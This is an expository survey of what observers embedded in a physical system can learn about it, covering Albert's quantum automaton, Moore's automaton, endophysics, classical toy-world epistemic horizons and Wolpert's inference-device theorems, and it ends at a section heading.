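A system can be entangled with its surroundings without being able to detect this by examining itself. Suppose a bit a and an apparatus c are in the superposition (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. An external observer can distinguish this state from a mixture, in which a and c are in either |0⟩|0⟩ or |1⟩|1⟩ with probability 1/2 each, by measuring a joint quantity B over many runs. B is sensitive to interference between the two terms, so its average is 1 for the superposition and 0 for the mixture.

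The apparatus c cannot do this alone, because its restriction, which physicists calculate with the partial trace, is the same mixed state in both cases. In 1996 Breuer concluded that an apparatus cannot determine whether the joint system it belongs to is in a superposition or a mixture, and that it may systematically mistake a superposition for a mixture. He called this subjective decoherence. In ordinary decoherence, the surroundings make the interference practically impossible for anyone to observe, but here an external observer can still measure it.

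*Quantum Measurements, Information and Dual States Representations* (Mayburov, 2000) rejects this conclusion, arguing that the partial trace only summarises many runs. Mayburov argues that the restrictions differ in individual runs, so Breuer's theorem does not apply and c could tell a superposition from a mixture by considering the runs one by one.

The objection does not give c a way to do this. Reading c over many runs produces a random string of 0s and 1s, and each string is as probable in one case as in the other. Mayburov also accepts that c cannot measure B, because B is incompatible with the quantity c has recorded. Mayburov changes quantum theory by adding a second component to the quantum state to represent the single result an observer sees.

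Brodutch and colleagues assume that the partial trace completely describes a part, but they note that this may not be true in theories with hidden variables, in which systems have properties beyond their quantum state. In one such theory, David Bohm's, the pointer has a definite position in every run. But according to *Explaining the unobserved*, the theory's predictions match those of standard quantum theory when the particles' positions have the usual probabilities. In that case, c still cannot distinguish the superposition from the mixture.

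### Albert's quantum automaton

In papers published in 1983 and 1987, the philosopher of physics David Albert described an embedded observer, a quantum automaton, that can make a combination of accurate predictions about itself that no external observer can make about it.

A simple version has a bit a and two memory registers, c and d. The bit starts in the known state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and the automaton copies its value into c. This leaves a and c in the entangled state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. Now let O be a joint quantity of a and c that is certain to be +1 in this state and −1 in any state orthogonal to it. The automaton measures O and records the result in d. Because the result was certain, the measurement does not disturb the state of a and c, and the whole system ends up in this state:

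(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)|+1⟩/√2

Yurov's *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata* explains that Albert defines the error of a prediction as the predicted value minus the actual value. A prediction is accurate if a measurement of its error is certain to give 0. The record in c meets this standard because c equals a in both terms of the superposition, and the record in d meets it because O is certain to be +1. Yet a and O are incompatible, and a has no definite value in any quantum state where O is certain to be +1.

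An external observer who knows how the automaton works can also predict that O is +1. But to find out the value of a, she has to measure it or ask the automaton, and either way her memory becomes entangled with a and c. A measurement of O would then give +1 with probability 1/2. If the automaton tells her the result, it loses its advantage too, because O is then equally uncertain for both of them.

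The automaton has this advantage because c is part of what O describes. Measuring O can disturb the values of a and c, but not the agreement between them. The external observer's record of a is not part of what O describes, so measuring O can destroy its agreement with a. Vaidman, in *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, describes this as a privilege of the observer, who alone can know certain facts about himself.

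It is disputed whether the automaton knows both values. Monton (1998), in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement*, argues that we can predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities but cannot know both at once. One difficulty is that c is still in a superposition, so an accurate record in Albert's sense need not contain one definite value. If c took a definite value, as in theories where superpositions of large objects physically collapse, measuring O would give +1 only half the time.

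*Explaining the unobserved* points out another difficulty, which is that O is incompatible with both the quantity the observer first measured and the content of her memory. Measuring O after a collapse may change the value her memory holds. The record in c would still match a's present value, but it might not match the value recorded earlier.

Yurov interprets the automaton as able to "understand" both a formal system and a Gödel sentence that the system cannot prove. In this argument, incompatible physical quantities represent the sentence and the proof procedure, and the automaton has accurate records of both. Yurov acknowledges that this does not mean the automaton can prove the sentence. The argument also does not show that Albert's result depends on Gödel's theorem.

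Measuring something like O is realistic for a few quantum bits, and quantum error correction relies on similar joint measurements. For a human observer, *Explaining the unobserved* describes it as far beyond experimental reach, because it would require controlling decoherence in the brain. Even one photon that carried away information about the first result would spoil the measurement.

The automaton is consistent with Breuer's theorem. It detects interference between a and c, which c could not do alone, but the result is in d, which O does not describe. An apparatus made of c and d together still cannot distinguish all the states of a, c and d. *Agreement and Compatibility in Wigner's Friend Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about Wigner's friend, an observer whom someone outside describes as a quantum system. It argues that quantum theory does not strictly allow the friend to measure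 herself, and that a rigorous treatment must give her a separate memory.

The automaton also needs information about how a was prepared. If α and β were unknown, a single copy would not be enough to determine which joint quantity was certain to be +1.

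## Endophysics: describing physics from inside

Albert's automaton can make predictions about itself that no external observer can make. Endophysics, or "physics from within", is a programme begun by the German biochemist Otto Rössler to study such differences between how a world appears to its inhabitants and how an outsider would describe it. Rössler (1996) defines its subject in *Ultraperspective and Endophysics* as the physical properties of the world that exist only from the inside. The American physicist David Finkelstein supplied the name. Rössler recalls in *Endophysik* that Finkelstein accepted the terms "physics from outside" and "physics from inside" but suggested "exophysics" and "endophysics" as handier.

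### Changes that no one inside can notice

The idea is much older than the name "endophysics". Around 1755 the physicist Roger Boscovich asked what would happen if every distance in the universe shrank while all angles and proportions stayed the same. Observers and their rulers would shrink too, so nobody would notice. Svozil (2009), in *Time generated by intrinsic observers*, quotes Boscovich's further remark that we cannot observe a movement we share with the whole universe.

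The three-bit machine has a version of this. Suppose an observer can only check whether two bits are equal. In state 101, a and c are equal and b differs from both. Flipping every bit gives 010, where every comparison gives the same result as before, so the observer can't distinguish the two states however many comparisons it makes. The size of the apparatus, which matters in Breuer's theorem, makes no difference here. Whether the observer is missing part of the complete state depends on the theory. If only proportions are real, the original and shrunken universes are the same.

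In 1978 Tommaso Toffoli discussed the role of the observer in uniform systems, which follow the same rule everywhere, and Svozil cites him for the term "embedded". Rössler proposed building model worlds because people cannot step outside their own. They can simulate a world in a computer, include an observer described particle by particle, and compare what that observer registers with what the programmer sees.

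Rössler's main physical example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones by opening and closing a tiny trapdoor. It could then get work out of heat without a temperature difference, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Leo Szilard and Léon Brillouin argued that the demon could not make a net gain, but Rössler points out that they assumed the demon belongs to the same world as the gas. A programmer who simulates a gas can change the tenth decimal place of a molecule's position. Rössler concludes that the second law is a law of endophysics. The usual proofs indeed do not cover the programmer, but the second law applies only to systems free from outside interference, and the programmer is interfering with the simulated gas.

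Rössler (1992), in *Chaos and Endophysics*, similarly argues that an observer inside a chaotic system cannot predict its future, even if the system is classical, because tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly. Someone simulating the system on a computer, however, can rerun it from exactly the same numbers.

### Moore's automaton

The programme's clearest mathematical example predates it. In 1956 Edward Moore described a deterministic machine with four states. It continuously displays an output, 0 or 1, that depends only on its present state, and it changes state when it receives an input, also 0 or 1. Calude, Mills and Mills (2004), in *A Uniform Approach to Test Computational Complementarity*, give its rules:

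| Present state | Output displayed | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An experimenter knows this table but not the machine's starting state. If the display shows 1, the machine started in state 4. If it shows 0, the machine started in state 1, 2 or 3, and the experimenter has to choose an input.

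Input 0 sends state 2 to state 1, which displays 0, and sends states 1 and 3 to state 4, which displays 1. The experimenter therefore learns whether the machine started in state 2. If it did not, it is now in state 4, and no later experiment can show whether it started in 1 or 3. Input 1 reveals whether the machine started in state 3, but it sends both 1 and 2 to state 3. Each input erases the distinction that the other would have revealed, and no experiment can establish that the machine started in state 1.

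A second machine that started in the same state would solve the problem. The experimenter could give input 0 to one copy and input 1 to the other. If the first then displays 1 and the second displays 0, both started in state 1.

The experimenter does know the machine's present state after a single input. For example, if the display goes from 0 to 1 after input 0, the machine must now be in state 4. Moore's result is therefore a limit on reconstructing the machine's past state, whereas Breuer's theorem concerns a system's present state.

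Calude and colleagues distinguish this case from a weaker one, in which every starting state can be identified by some experiment but no single experiment works for all of them. In their example, states 1 and 3 display 1, and states 2 and 4 display 0. Either input leaves states 1 and 2 unchanged. Input 0 sends states 3 and 4 to state 2, and input 1 sends them to state 1. Input 0 therefore identifies starting states 1 and 3 but can't distinguish 2 from 4. Input 1 identifies 2 and 4 but can't distinguish 1 from 3.

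This weaker limit holds only if the experimenter fixes the inputs in advance. Someone who looks at the display first can always identify the starting state by choosing input 0 when the display shows 1 and input 1 when it shows 0. Looking first does not help with Moore's machine, because states 1, 2 and 3 all display 0.

### Complementarity without quantum mechanics

In quantum mechanics, two quantities such as position and momentum are complementary if measuring one exactly rules out knowing the other exactly. Svozil writes in *Computational universes* that Finkelstein rediscovered Moore's paper. The effect in automata takes its name from *Computational complementarity* (Finkelstein and Finkelstein, 1983). *Factory of realities* (2016) describes a classical automaton that Finkelstein devised. Every measurement of the automaton's state changes that state, so the set of properties an experimenter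 can observe has a structure like that of a quantum system.

*Inexhaustible uncertainty* calls Moore's theorem a discrete analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Measuring an electron's initial position disturbs its velocity, just as testing whether Moore's machine started in one state can prevent the experimenter from finding out whether it started in another. The analogy is imperfect, because Moore's machine always has a definite state and the experimenter soon knows its current one, whereas no quantum state has exact values of both position and momentum.

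Svozil gives a simpler automaton with three states, in which the experimenter guesses the current state. The machine outputs 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, then moves to the guessed state. If the experimenter wrongly guesses state 1, they know that the machine started in state 2 or 3 but can no longer find out which. Each guess is a yes/no question about the starting state, and asking one rules out asking the other two. Measurements of an electron's spin along three different directions have the same logical structure.

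*Finite automata models of quantized systems* (Svozil, 2018) shows that coloured balls can reproduce this structure too. Each ball carries a red, a green and a blue digit. Type 1 has a red 0, type 2 a green 0 and type 3 a blue 0, and all the other digits are 1. An experimenter whose glasses pass only red light can tell type 1 from the rest but cannot tell type 2 from type 3. All three digits on each ball are definite, and someone without the glasses could read them.

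An automaton's actual starting state determines the answers to all yes/no questions about it. But Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that, for quantum systems with at least three mutually orthogonal states, yes/no questions cannot all be consistently assigned answers in advance if each answer must be the same whichever compatible questions are asked with it.

Some automata also behave in ways that quantum mechanics does not allow. In a four-state example of Svozil's, an experimenter can answer any two of the questions "Did it start in state 1?", "Did it start in state 2?" and "Did it start in state 3?" in one experiment, but no experiment can answer all three. With exact quantum measurements, if every pair in a set of yes/no questions can be answered together, one experiment can answer them all. Svozil suggests looking in nature for questions that can be answered in pairs but not all together,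 since finding them would be evidence for automaton models.

### Svozil's intrinsic observers

Svozil calls embedded observers "intrinsic" and external ones "extrinsic". He treats the single-copy case of Moore's experiment as intrinsic because an observer inside a world cannot get a fresh copy of that world.

Moore's experimenter, however, is outside the machine and cannot open it. The theorem follows from this limited access and from transitions that merge different states. Being inside the system could also limit an observer's access, but that needs a separate argument.

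Svozil makes such an argument for reversible worlds, in which different states never merge. He argues that an observer there cannot measure something, keep a copy of the result, run the experiment backwards and then measure something else. If the surroundings are reversible too, restoring the original state uses up all the information gained, including any copy. He compares this to the no-cloning theorem.

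This argument doesn't hold for classical bits. The three-bit machine's copying step is reversible, since doing it twice restores the starting state. If the machine has a fourth bit, d, which starts at 0, the observer can copy a into c, copy c into d, and then undo the first copy. This returns a and c to their starting values and leaves the result in d. The observer can store results safely this way until it runs out of blank bits. Svozil has a point about quantum bits, though. If a starts in a superposition, the record in d leaves a entangled with d, so a does not return to its original state.

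Another of Svozil's examples shows how observers inside a cellular automaton might measure time. The automaton is a row of cells that all update together by a fixed rule. Signals called rays travel one cell per step and bounce off mirrors. To synchronise two clocks, A and B, the observers follow Einstein's convention and assume that a ray takes as long to travel from A to B as to return.

In Svozil's example, both clocks move to the right at one cell every three steps. A ray leaves A at step 1, reaches B at step 4 and returns to A at step 5. From outside, the ray takes three steps to catch up with B but only one to return, because A is moving towards it. Observers inside the system assume that both trips take equally long, so they set A's clock one step ahead. The times become 2, 4 and 6, so each trip appears to take two steps.

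Svozil shows that this convention leads to the Lorentz transformations of special relativity, which relate the times and distances measured by observers in relative motion. Someone reading the program can see that the clocks are moving across the grid, but observers inside the world can't detect this motion from how the clocks are synchronised. Other laws of such a world might still reveal the motion, since Svozil does not require them to look the same to every moving observer.

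### Symmetrical measurement and self-reference

Quantum theory gives a precise meaning to Svozil's symmetrical picture of measurement, in which information passes both ways between observer and object. Suppose qubit a starts in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and qubit c in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The usual copying step leaves c unchanged and turns a into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, so the interaction that copies a's value into c can also copy c's sign into a. With classical bits, the step never changes a. The symmetry therefore comes from quantum theory, and it would be the same if c belonged to an external observer.

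In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) accepts that in classical physics a measurement can disturb its object as little as one likes, for instance when the object is a very heavy pendulum coupled to a very light one, the apparatus. He argues that in quantum mechanics the two must exchange at least one quantum of action, which limits how far the disturbance can be reduced.

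He also gives a diagonal argument. Let g(m, n) be the outcome that measurement n gives when applied to measurement m. Assume that measuring always disturbs the outcome, changing each outcome o into a different outcome δ(o). Define u(m) = δ(g(m, m)). No measurement h can give the outcome u(m) for every m, because g(h, h) would then have to equal δ(g(h, h)). When the only outcomes are 0 and 1, δ swaps them, and u is the flipped diagonal from Cantor's proof.

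The proof is valid, but its assumption is too strong for ordinary measurements. Copying a into c leaves a's value alone, and a repeatable quantum measurement does not change a value that was already definite. The argument also does not show that u corresponds to anything an experimenter would want to measure. (Jochen Szangolies has made a related use of self-reference to account for features of quantum mechanics.)

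In the same paper, Svozil infers from a theorem of Stephen Kleene's that a deterministic world capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. The theorem shows that there is a program that prints its own complete description whatever input it receives. This is consistent with the problem of the computer that lists its own memory, because the program's text stays the same while it runs, whereas the contents of memory change. Even with the complete theory, some events remain unpredictable because Turing's result still applies.

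### The programme's standing

Moore's result and the logical structures that Svozil derives from automata are theorems. Whether they explain complementarity in nature is a matter of interpretation. In *Undecidability everywhere?*, Svozil argues that if the universe is the product of a universal computation, its inhabitants will inevitably encounter complementarity, because a universal computer can simulate any finite automaton. This shows only that such a universe could contain machines like Moore's, and it could equally contain machines that display their whole state. Svozil himself says in *Computational universes* that the computational approach has had "little or no phenomenological impact".

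Rössler's claims go much further. In one of his models, an observer's microscopic motions keep switching between one pattern and its time-reversed counterpart, so the outside world seems to the observer to keep reversing cause and effect. In *Introduction to the Symposium*, Rössler says the Schrödinger equation follows from considerations of this kind. But in *Chaos and Endophysics*, he says the problem of working out what the inhabitants of a model world would observe is "currently unsolved", even in oversimplified cases. Without a solution, the claim about the Schrödinger equation has little support. It would also be hard to test, since Rössler holds that even written records could not correct the observer's false impression.

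Physicists give little weight to much of the wider endophysics literature, because it makes sweeping claims about time and the mind without a worked model or a testable prediction. *Endophysics, time & self-evolving universe*, for example, accuses physics of assuming "almost dogmatically" that people can detach themselves completely from their environment. The charge is unfair to Everett, who treated measuring devices as ordinary physical systems, and to Einstein, who, as Svozil points out, defined clocks and lengths by operations available inside the world.

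"Internal measurement" sounds similar but belongs mainly to theoretical biology. Koichiro Matsuno introduced it in the 1980s and Yukio-Pegio Gunji developed it. They regard organisms as observers on the same scale as what they observe, and see the resulting interactions as a source of development and evolution. They ask how living systems keep changing, whereas Moore and Svozil start from a fully specified machine and ask which of its states an observer can tell apart.

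## What an embedded observer can learn in a classical toy world

Gonda and colleagues study an observer that, unlike Moore's experimenter, is inside the world it observes. That world is a model made of classical particles that follow deterministic laws. The observer, which they call the subject, is made of the same kind of particles as the object it studies and can learn about the object only by interacting with it. Many subjects in this world face an epistemic horizon, which is a limit that the physics of learning places on what an embedded observer can learn.

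*Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) first derived such a limit in an earlier model, which this one extends. These limits depend on the model's laws, whereas Wolpert's hold whatever the laws of physics are.

### The rules of the model

Each particle has a position and a momentum, so the complete state of n particles is a list of 2n numbers. Interactions are linear, so each new number is a sum of multiples of the old ones. As in classical mechanics generally, interactions must also preserve the Poisson bracket, a number that shows whether two quantities are compatible.

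For one particle with position x and momentum p, the bracket of ax + bp with cx + dp is ad − bc, so the bracket of x with p is 1. For several particles, the bracket is the sum of each particle's contribution. Two quantities are compatible if their bracket is 0. Quantities that belong to different particles are therefore compatible. The rule is that the new positions and momenta, written in terms of the old ones, must have the same brackets with each other as the old ones.

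The manifest variable defines which differences in the subject's state count as its record. The record can cover none of that state, all of it, or half of it, as when a pointer's position counts but its momentum does not.

The ready state is whatever is fixed about the measuring system before the interaction. Again, either nothing is fixed, half is fixed (for example, the positions are 0 but the momenta could be anything), or everything is fixed. Nothing is fixed about the object, because any earlier knowledge of it would have to come from an earlier measurement.

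Finally, the subject may learn about the object's state before the interaction, its state just after the interaction, or both. A repeatable measurement gives information about both, because it reveals something that was true before the interaction and is still true afterwards.

### Measuring a position

Suppose the object is a particle with position 3 and momentum 8. The subject is a pointer with position 0 and momentum 2. Only its position is fixed in advance, and only its position counts as its record. Fankhauser and colleagues give an interaction that measures the object's position:

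| Quantity | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's position, x | Stays the same | 3 | 3 |
| Object's momentum, p | Becomes p − P | 8 | 6 |
| Pointer's position, X | Becomes X + x | 0 | 3 |
| Pointer's momentum, P | Stays the same | 2 | 2 |

The pointer now reads 3, which was the object's position and still is. The reading does not reveal the object's momentum, because the pointer would read 3 whatever p was. The interaction has also changed that momentum by an amount the subject does not know. If P had been 7, the object's momentum would have fallen to 1, and the pointer would still have read 3.

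Some disturbance of this kind is unavoidable. The pointer's new position, X + x, and the object's new momentum belong to different particles, so their Poisson bracket must be 0. If the object's momentum stayed at p, the bracket would be 1. Changing the momentum to p − P adds −1, which brings the total to 0.

Fankhauser and colleagues point out that the usual classical assumption, that an observer can correct for the disturbance, holds only if the observer knows the apparatus's initial momentum.

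### Measuring momentum and then position

A subject with two pointers can try to learn both the object's position and its momentum. Suppose both pointers start at position 0, with momenta 2 and 7. The first pointer measures the object's momentum and reads 8, but its own momentum of 2 shifts the object from position 3 to position 5. The second pointer then measures the object's position and reads 5, but its own momentum of 7 reduces the object's momentum from 8 to 1.

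| Time | Object's position | Object's momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Before both measurements | 3 | 8 |
| Between them | 5 | 8 |
| After both | 5 | 1 |

The readings 8 and 5 give the object's complete state between the two measurements. But by the time the subject has both readings, the object is no longer in that state. If only the pointers' positions count as the record, the subject can't work out the object's starting position or its final momentum.

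The subject might try to measure its own momentum and correct for the disturbance. Fankhauser and colleagues consider a third pointer that measures the first pointer's momentum in advance. This measurement shifts the first pointer's position by the third pointer's unknown momentum. The first pointer no longer starts at 0, so its reading does not reveal the object's momentum. Adding a fourth pointer to measure the third one's momentum leads to the same problem, and so on without end.

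The result is different if the subject's whole state, including both momenta, counts as its record. The subject can then subtract 2 from 5 to get the object's starting position, 3, and subtract 7 from 8 to get the object's final momentum, 1. It therefore knows the object's complete state before, between and after the measurements. But the measurement is not repeatable, because the object has changed from position 3 and momentum 8 to position 5 and momentum 1. Gonda and colleagues use a general version of this interaction, which Google's AI model Gemini suggested.

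### The swap

A single pointer can also exchange states with the object. If the pointer starts with position 0 and momentum 2, and the object with position 3 and momentum 8, they end up with each other's values. The pointer then holds the object's complete original state, which the object no longer has.

The swap works whatever state the pointer starts in. A subject whose whole state is its record learns everything about the object's past, while one whose record is just its position learns only that the object was at 3. Like the swap of two bits, this is not a repeatable measurement. In this model, a subject's whole state can count as its record by assumption, whereas nobody can read the amplitudes of the stored state after a quantum swap.

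### The 27 cases

Three kinds of record, three kinds of ready state and three types of learning make 27 cases. In nine of them the record is empty and the subject learns nothing. The table shows how much the subject can learn in the other 18.

| Ready state | Record | Past state | Repeatable measurement | Future state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | Half of own state | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
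| Nothing fixed | Whole own state | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half fixed | Half of own state | Half | Half | Half |
| Half fixed | Whole own state | Everything | **Half** | Everything |
| Everything fixed | Half of own state | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Everything fixed | Whole own state | Everything | Everything | Everything |

"Half" means that the subject can learn any set of mutually compatible quantities. For an object with n particles, such a set contains at most n independent quantities out of 2n. The set can mix positions and momenta. With two particles, for example, a subject can learn both the distance x₁ − x₂ and the total momentum p₁ + p₂, because the particles' contributions to the bracket, 1 and −1, cancel.

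The past is easier to learn about than the future because a record of the past can be the only remaining trace of what it describes, as after a swap, whereas a prediction has to match something that is also present in the object. If nothing about the ready state is fixed, every combination of final states of the object and the subject is possible, so the record gives no information about the object's new state. Gonda and colleagues note that this holds in any theory with reversible dynamics.

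### Why access to one's whole state is not enough

Fankhauser and colleagues assumed that a subject's record covers only half of its own state, and thought that a subject with direct access to its whole state could learn more than the horizon allows. Gonda and colleagues show that such a subject can do this when learning about the past or the future, but not through repeatable measurements. If the ready state is only half fixed, even a subject whose record is its whole state can repeatably learn at most half of the object's variables.

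The proof uses the bracket rule. Suppose the positions in the ready state are fixed and the momenta are not.

1. Suppose a repeatable measurement reveals two quantities, Z₁ and Z₂. Afterwards the object still has its old value of Z₁, and the subject's record contains the value of Z₂.
2. The object's Z₁ and the record of Z₂ belong to different systems, so their bracket is 0.
3. In terms of the starting state, each is the original quantity plus, at most, some combination of the ready system's positions. The ready system's momenta cannot appear, because they could have any value and would make the results unreliable.
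4. The ready system's positions are compatible with each other and with every quantity of the object, so they add nothing to the bracket. The bracket of Z₁ with Z₂ must therefore be 0.

This argument does not depend on how much of its own state the subject can access. A subject that knows its own momentum can work out how it disturbed the object, but the disturbance has still happened.

A fully fixed ready state removes the limit because the momenta are then known and can appear in step 3. If both pointers in the earlier example are certain to start with momentum 0, they do not disturb the object. They read 8 and 3, and the object keeps its momentum of 8 and its position of 3. The subject has made a repeatable measurement of the object's complete state, even if only the pointers' positions count as its record.

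Such a subject has to be larger than the object. A subject whose state consists of 4n numbers has a record of 2n positions, which is enough for an object whose state has 2n numbers. In the example, two pointers with four numbers between them record a particle with two. The subject could not record an object its own size, because 2n numbers would have to determine 4n. For the same reason, the record cannot specify the subject's own complete state. Interleaving the digits of two numbers into one, as the pointer in the other example does, is not possible here because the interactions are linear.

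A subject whose record is its whole state can learn more. After it measures the object's momentum and position with two pointers, its own state determines the object's present state, and so the complete state of the two together. This is consistent with Breuer's theorem. The pointers' fixed starting positions rule out many joint states, as the exclusive-or law did in the three-bit machine, so the state of a part can determine the state of the whole. However, this assumes that the subject knows its own state. The model includes no process by which the subject reads its own momentum, and adding a pointer to do so starts the regress again.

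### Where ready states come from

No process inside the model can create a ready state, because no allowed interaction reduces the number of quantities that are free to vary. Fankhauser and colleagues had argued that a subject could choose to measure only when its pointer happened to be in the right position. Gonda and colleagues now reject this argument, because making an interaction depend on the pointer's position is itself a physical process that can break the bracket rule. Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio (2022), in *Toys can't play*, reached a similar conclusion about agents in a related theory.

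Ready states therefore have to come from outside the model. Gonda and colleagues suggest that the universe may have begun in a low-entropy state that observers can draw on, and mention sunlight as a reliable source for living organisms. What a subject learns then depends on whether the measuring system actually started in the assumed state.

### Spekkens's knowledge-balance principle

The limit of one half first appeared as a postulate in Spekkens's *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states*. The paper bases a toy theory on the knowledge-balance principle, under which an observer who knows as much as possible about a system's state knows exactly half of what there is to know.

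The simplest system in this theory has four possible states, numbered 1 to 4. Two yes/no questions are enough to identify the state, for example "Is it 1 or 2?" and "Is it 1 or 3?", but an observer can know the answer to only one of them at a time. Suppose she knows that the state is 1 or 2, and a repeatable measurement then shows that it is 1 or 3. If the measurement had not disturbed the system, she would know that the state was 1, which this limit forbids. Spekkens infers that the measurement must have disturbed the system. Gonda and colleagues instead start with the disturbance and derive the limit from it.

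*Quasi-quantization* (Spekkens, 2014) restated the restriction in a form that also applies to continuous quantities. In this form, an observer can know two linear quantities together only if their Poisson bracket is 0, which is the same limit that Fankhauser and colleagues derived. But the limit of one half holds in only five of the 27 cases, and in none of those where the ready state is fully fixed. Explaining Spekkens's principle this way therefore also requires explaining why observers never have fully fixed ready states.

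Spekkens's theory reproduces many quantum effects, including no-cloning and teleportation, but not violations of Bell inequalities. These violations are correlations between distant entangled particles that are too strong for any theory in which each particle has its own definite properties and nothing acts at a distance. Particles in Gonda and colleagues' model have such properties, so the model cannot fully explain quantum uncertainty either.

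### Limits of the linear model

Linear interactions cover free particles, ideal springs and other systems whose energy is at most quadratic in position and momentum. For other forces, such as gravity, the model describes only small deviations from a given motion.

The model also treats each quantity as either exactly fixed or completely unknown, whereas real instruments usually narrow a quantity to a range. In the two-pointer example, suppose the subject knows that the first pointer's momentum is between 1.9 and 2.1. It can then work out that the object started between 2.9 and 3.1, even if only its pointers' positions count as its record. In quantum theory, Planck's constant sets a minimum for such uncertainties, but the model has no counterpart to it. The model therefore proves that a deterministic world can place strict limits on its observers, but not that real classical instruments face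 them.

### What a quantum observer could predict

In *Epistemic Boundaries and Quantum Uncertainty*, Fankhauser (2023) asked whether any observer could predict measurement results better than quantum theory does. In his thought experiment, a source sends one particle of an entangled pair to Alice and the other to Bob. Each chooses one of several measurements to make on their particle and gets 0 or 1. A third observer, Maggie, has a box whose reading improves her predictions of Alice's results. If the pair is maximally entangled, quantum theory gives each of Alice's two possible results a probability of 1/2, so to predict better, Maggie would sometimes have to know that one result is more likely.

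Fankhauser proves that Maggie cannot have this advantage if the following conditions all hold:

- Observers base their predictions only on data they can access.
- Alice's and Bob's choices of measurement are independent of the box.
- No one can send signals faster than light.
- Maggie's reading has a single value, which she can reliably report to Alice.

In the proof, Alice and Bob each have N possible measurements, arranged in a chain. Quantum theory predicts a particular pattern of results for each pair of neighbouring measurements, with a small probability of failure. These probabilities add up to 2N sin²(π/4N), which is about 0.12 for N = 10 and 0.012 for N = 100. If faster-than-light signalling is impossible, the average difference between Maggie's probabilities for 0 and 1 cannot exceed this total. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the difference must be zero.

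If Maggie cannot reliably report her reading, she could in principle predict Alice's results with certainty. In Bohm's theory, for example, she might do so by knowing the particles' exact positions, but telling Alice would disturb her record. Albert's automaton likewise loses its advantage when it shares its result. Fankhauser compares such an observer to Laplace's demon, which must stay outside the universe it describes to avoid contradictions.

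Unlike the horizons in the toy world, this limit does not depend on how Maggie is built or on her ready state. The proof applies to maximally entangled pairs, and Fankhauser notes that no general proof exists for single systems.

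## Wolpert's limits on devices that observe, predict and remember

David Wolpert, a computer scientist trained in physics, derived limits that do not depend on any particular laws, unlike those in Gonda and colleagues' toy world. In observation, prediction and memory, someone sets up a device with a question about the universe, and the device ends up with a right or wrong answer.

### Inference devices

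A history is everything that happens in a universe, from beginning to end. Let U be the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow. A physical quantity is then a function on U. The weather at Greenwich at noon tomorrow, for example, is "cloudy" in some histories and "clear" in others.

A device is part of the universe, so its setup and its answer also depend on the history. Wolpert therefore defines an inference device as a pair of functions on U:

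- The setup function X gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function Y gives its answer, "yes" or "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

A device weakly infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?". In symbols, for each γ there is a setup x such that, in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

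Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a small example with three histories:

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | No | 1 |
| c | 1 | No | 2 |

For the question "Is Γ 1?", the device uses setup 1, which occurs in histories a and c. It correctly answers "yes" in a, where Γ is 1, and "no" in c, where Γ is 2.

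For "Is Γ 2?", the device uses setup 2, which occurs only in history b. Γ is 1 there, so the device's answer, "no", is also correct. The device therefore weakly infers Γ. Setup 1 would fail for this question because it gives "yes" in history a, where Γ is 1, and "no" in history c, where Γ is 2.

With setup 1, the device's answer varies with the value of Γ, as in an observation. With setup 2, the device is right because its setup rules out any value of Γ other than 1. Both cases satisfy Wolpert's definition, as does even a device that is right by accident.

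The exclusive-or machine, whose states are 000, 011, 101 and 110, is also an inference device if b is its setup and c is its answer, with 1 meaning "yes". When b is 0, c equals a and answers "Is a 1?". When b is 1, c is the opposite of a and answers "Is a 0?". The device therefore weakly infers a.

### The first demon theorem

Wolpert's first result is that every device has some quantity it cannot infer. One such quantity is its own answer, Y. To infer Y, the device would need one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer yes?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?". The second setup cannot exist, because both "yes" and "no" would be wrong answers to that question.

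Either answer to the first question is correct, but the device cannot answer the second correctly. If it answers "yes", its answer is not "no", so it is wrong. If it answers "no", its answer is "no", so it should have said "yes".

Wolpert calls this the first Laplace's demon theorem, because it means that no intelligence inside a universe can reliably predict everything about it. The device can fail even on a question that doesn't mention it. Suppose a computer in a deterministic world gives its answer at 11 a.m. Let H be the set of all states that the universe could be in at noon if the computer has answered "yes". Someone asks the computer whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it answers "yes", the universe will be in H, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the universe will be outside H, as long as different states never evolve into the same state, so that answer is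 wrong too.

More computing power does not help, and neither does giving the computer the correct answer in advance. Suppose the computer is going to say "yes", which makes "no" the correct answer, and that answer is stored in its program. If the computer said "no" instead, the correct answer would be "yes" and the stored answer would be wrong.

Laplace could not escape the theorem by building a second demon to answer the question the first cannot answer correctly, and an overseer to choose between them. The two demons and the overseer together form a single device with its own final answer, so the theorem applies to that device too.

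The proof does not depend on chaos, the speed of light or quantum uncertainty. It would apply even to a machine that could compute things no Turing machine can. It also does not assume any order of events, so it covers measuring instruments and memories as well as predictors. In a deterministic world, for example, a recording device could not correctly answer at 11 a.m. whether the universe was, at 10 a.m., in a state that would lead the device to answer "no".

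The theorem holds under any physical laws, but applying it to another time depends on those laws, because some fact about that time must match the device's answer. If random events influence the answer, the state of the universe at 10 a.m. may not determine the device's answer at 11, and the recording device's question would then have no clear meaning.

### How much the theorem rules out

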